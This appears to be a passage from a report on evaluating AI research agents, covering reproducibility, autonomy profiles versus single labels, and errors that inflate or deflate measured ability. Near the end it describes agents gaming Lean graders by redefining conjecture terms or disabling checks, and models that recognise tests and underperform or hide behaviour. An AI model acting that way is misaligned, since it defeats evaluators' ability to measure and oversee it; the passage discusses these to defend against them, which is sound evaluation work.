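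To support a claim of reliability, developers therefore have to report every attempt, including abandoned runs and runs with different prompts. The public evidence is often insufficient. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out parts of research. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

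Repeating a whole test and reporting the best result causes the same problem. Suppose a model's true success rate is 45%, and it needs ten successes in 20 tasks to pass. It has a 41% chance of passing on one try, but a 79% chance of passing at least once in three tries with fresh tasks. Möltner and colleagues calculated the effect for the medical exams, which students could retake twice. If students learned nothing between attempts, about half of those below the required standard would eventually pass.

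### A profile or a single label

An evaluator can publish a profile with a separate rating for each kind of work instead of a single level. The team that built *ZGCM-1* prefers a profile for its own use of AI. Nine core contributors each rated 11 types of task from L1 to L5, and the team then agreed on a level for each type.

| Agreed level | What AI does | Types of task |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | Plans, carries out and revises the work within goals and limits that people define | Experimentation and monitoring; deployment |
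| L3 | Manages and adapts routine work, but needs approval for important decisions | Data cleaning; data acquisition; synthetic data; low-level computing routines; training and inference frameworks; management of computing resources; model evaluation |
| L2 | Follows procedures that people have specified | Model architecture; learning algorithms |

A single label would be L3 if based on the typical task and L2 if based on the weakest. A new team member couldn't tell from either label that agents can run experiments with little help, or that people still have to direct the design of learning algorithms. The scale measures autonomy, so L4 doesn't mean the researcher level.

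Disagreement between contributors is another reason for caution about a single label. Seven contributors gave model evaluation an L4, one gave it an L3 and one an L1. Across all 11 types, contributors' average ratings ranged from 2.2 to 3.7. These averages are rough because the steps between levels may not be equal, but a label from one person would clearly depend on whom the team asked.

Barres and colleagues tested models and found that a general index of AI capabilities correlated at 0.87 with results on most of their checks, but at only 0.30 with results on whether an agent kept information confidential. A single index can therefore summarise many abilities quite well but be a poor guide to an important one.

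There are also good arguments for a single label. A safety policy eventually has to trigger or not trigger, and an official may not have time to interpret 11 ratings. The OECD uses five-level scales because people outside the field can understand them, although it publishes nine such scales instead of combining them into one.

A single label also needs less data than a separate score for each type of work. Suppose an evaluator runs 220 tasks and the model succeeds on 70% of them. The interval for that success rate is 64% to 76%. If the tasks were divided evenly among 11 types of work, each type would have only 20, and a 70% success rate on one type would have an interval of 48% to 85%.

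The best compromise is to publish the profile and derive a label from it by a stated rule, which can vary with the purpose. The label should depend on the model's strongest relevant ability when the concern is what harm it might do, and on its weakest when the aim is to have it carry out a whole project unsupervised.

### Errors that place a model too high

Unrecorded human help can make coder-level work look like researcher-level work. Adamczewski and Bloom note that mathematically skilled users may have steered announced discoveries through unpublished prompts. Their test prevents this by giving each model the same problems in a published harness, with no messages from people. To check a past discovery, someone outside the project can give the model the original request several times, without the later messages. If it never succeeds, the help may have been essential.

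When a program can't check the answer, a lenient grader can inflate a model's success rate. Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade agents' work without the detailed checks that came with each task, and four of them missed more than half of the failed runs. Even a much better grader, one that passes every success and only one failure in five, would give a 20% success rate to a model that never succeeds. That is the same as the invented model's unaided rate on unfamiliar tasks.

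An evaluator can test a grader by giving it work of known quality. For each task, Barres and colleagues prepared one correct run that had to pass every check and about seven deliberately flawed runs that had to fail the relevant checks. Graders of research also need the logs. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study in which audits for hidden flaws in method were 53.7% accurate from the manuscript alone, hardly better than guessing, and 81.5% accurate with records of the work. In another study it cites, AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers.

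Agents can also game a strict grader. An agent that has to prove a conjecture in Lean could redefine one of the conjecture's terms to make the statement trivially true, or switch off part of the checking. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, the proof goes to a separate system that the agent can't alter, which compares the statement and its definitions with a trusted copy and checks the whole proof again. Experimental work has no equally strong safeguard, but an evaluator can rerun the agent's method on data the agent has never had access to, and have a person read a sample of the successes.

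### Errors that place a model too low

A poor harness can make a capable model fail, for example by hiding an important file or cutting off a long calculation. A simple check is to have a skilled person attempt a few of the tasks with the same tools and instructions. If the person can't finish them either, the set-up is probably at fault. Running the model in a second harness also helps.

The required form of the answer can have the same effect. A model in Adamczewski and Bloom's test might find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, perhaps because Lean's library lacks a standard theorem the argument needs. Mathematicians could check for this by reading a sample of the failed attempts.

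Low budgets also hide ability. Three of the five conjectures that GPT-6 Astra solved took more than $300 in every successful attempt, and one solution cost $1,384. The harness counted the model's usage at roughly half its real price, so the model spent more than intended and solved a third conjecture in the main test, for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that solution from the score.

To see whether a budget is too low, an evaluator can repeat a sample of failed tasks with several times as much money and time. If the success rate hardly changes, the budget probably wasn't the problem. Extra effort corrects some kinds of mistake more than others. In the simulated organisation, more reasoning reduced failures to take a required action by 30%, but forbidden actions, such as making an unauthorised promise, by only 10%.

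Deliberate underperformance is the hardest of these errors to detect. Chan and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour when they do. They worry that a model might hide bad behaviour, but a model that recognised a test could also hide an ability. Developers can also lower a score on purpose, as Anthropic did by limiting Fable 5's abilities in AI research.

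Evaluators should ask developers for a version without such limits. To look for underperformance by the model itself, they can compare its test results with its ordinary work on similar tasks. They can also train a copy on a few correct solutions and test it on different problems. A sudden large improvement would suggest the model already had the ability, since a few examples are rarely enough to teach a difficult skill. Neither check is conclusive, but evaluators should run both on a model that does unusually badly only on AI research.
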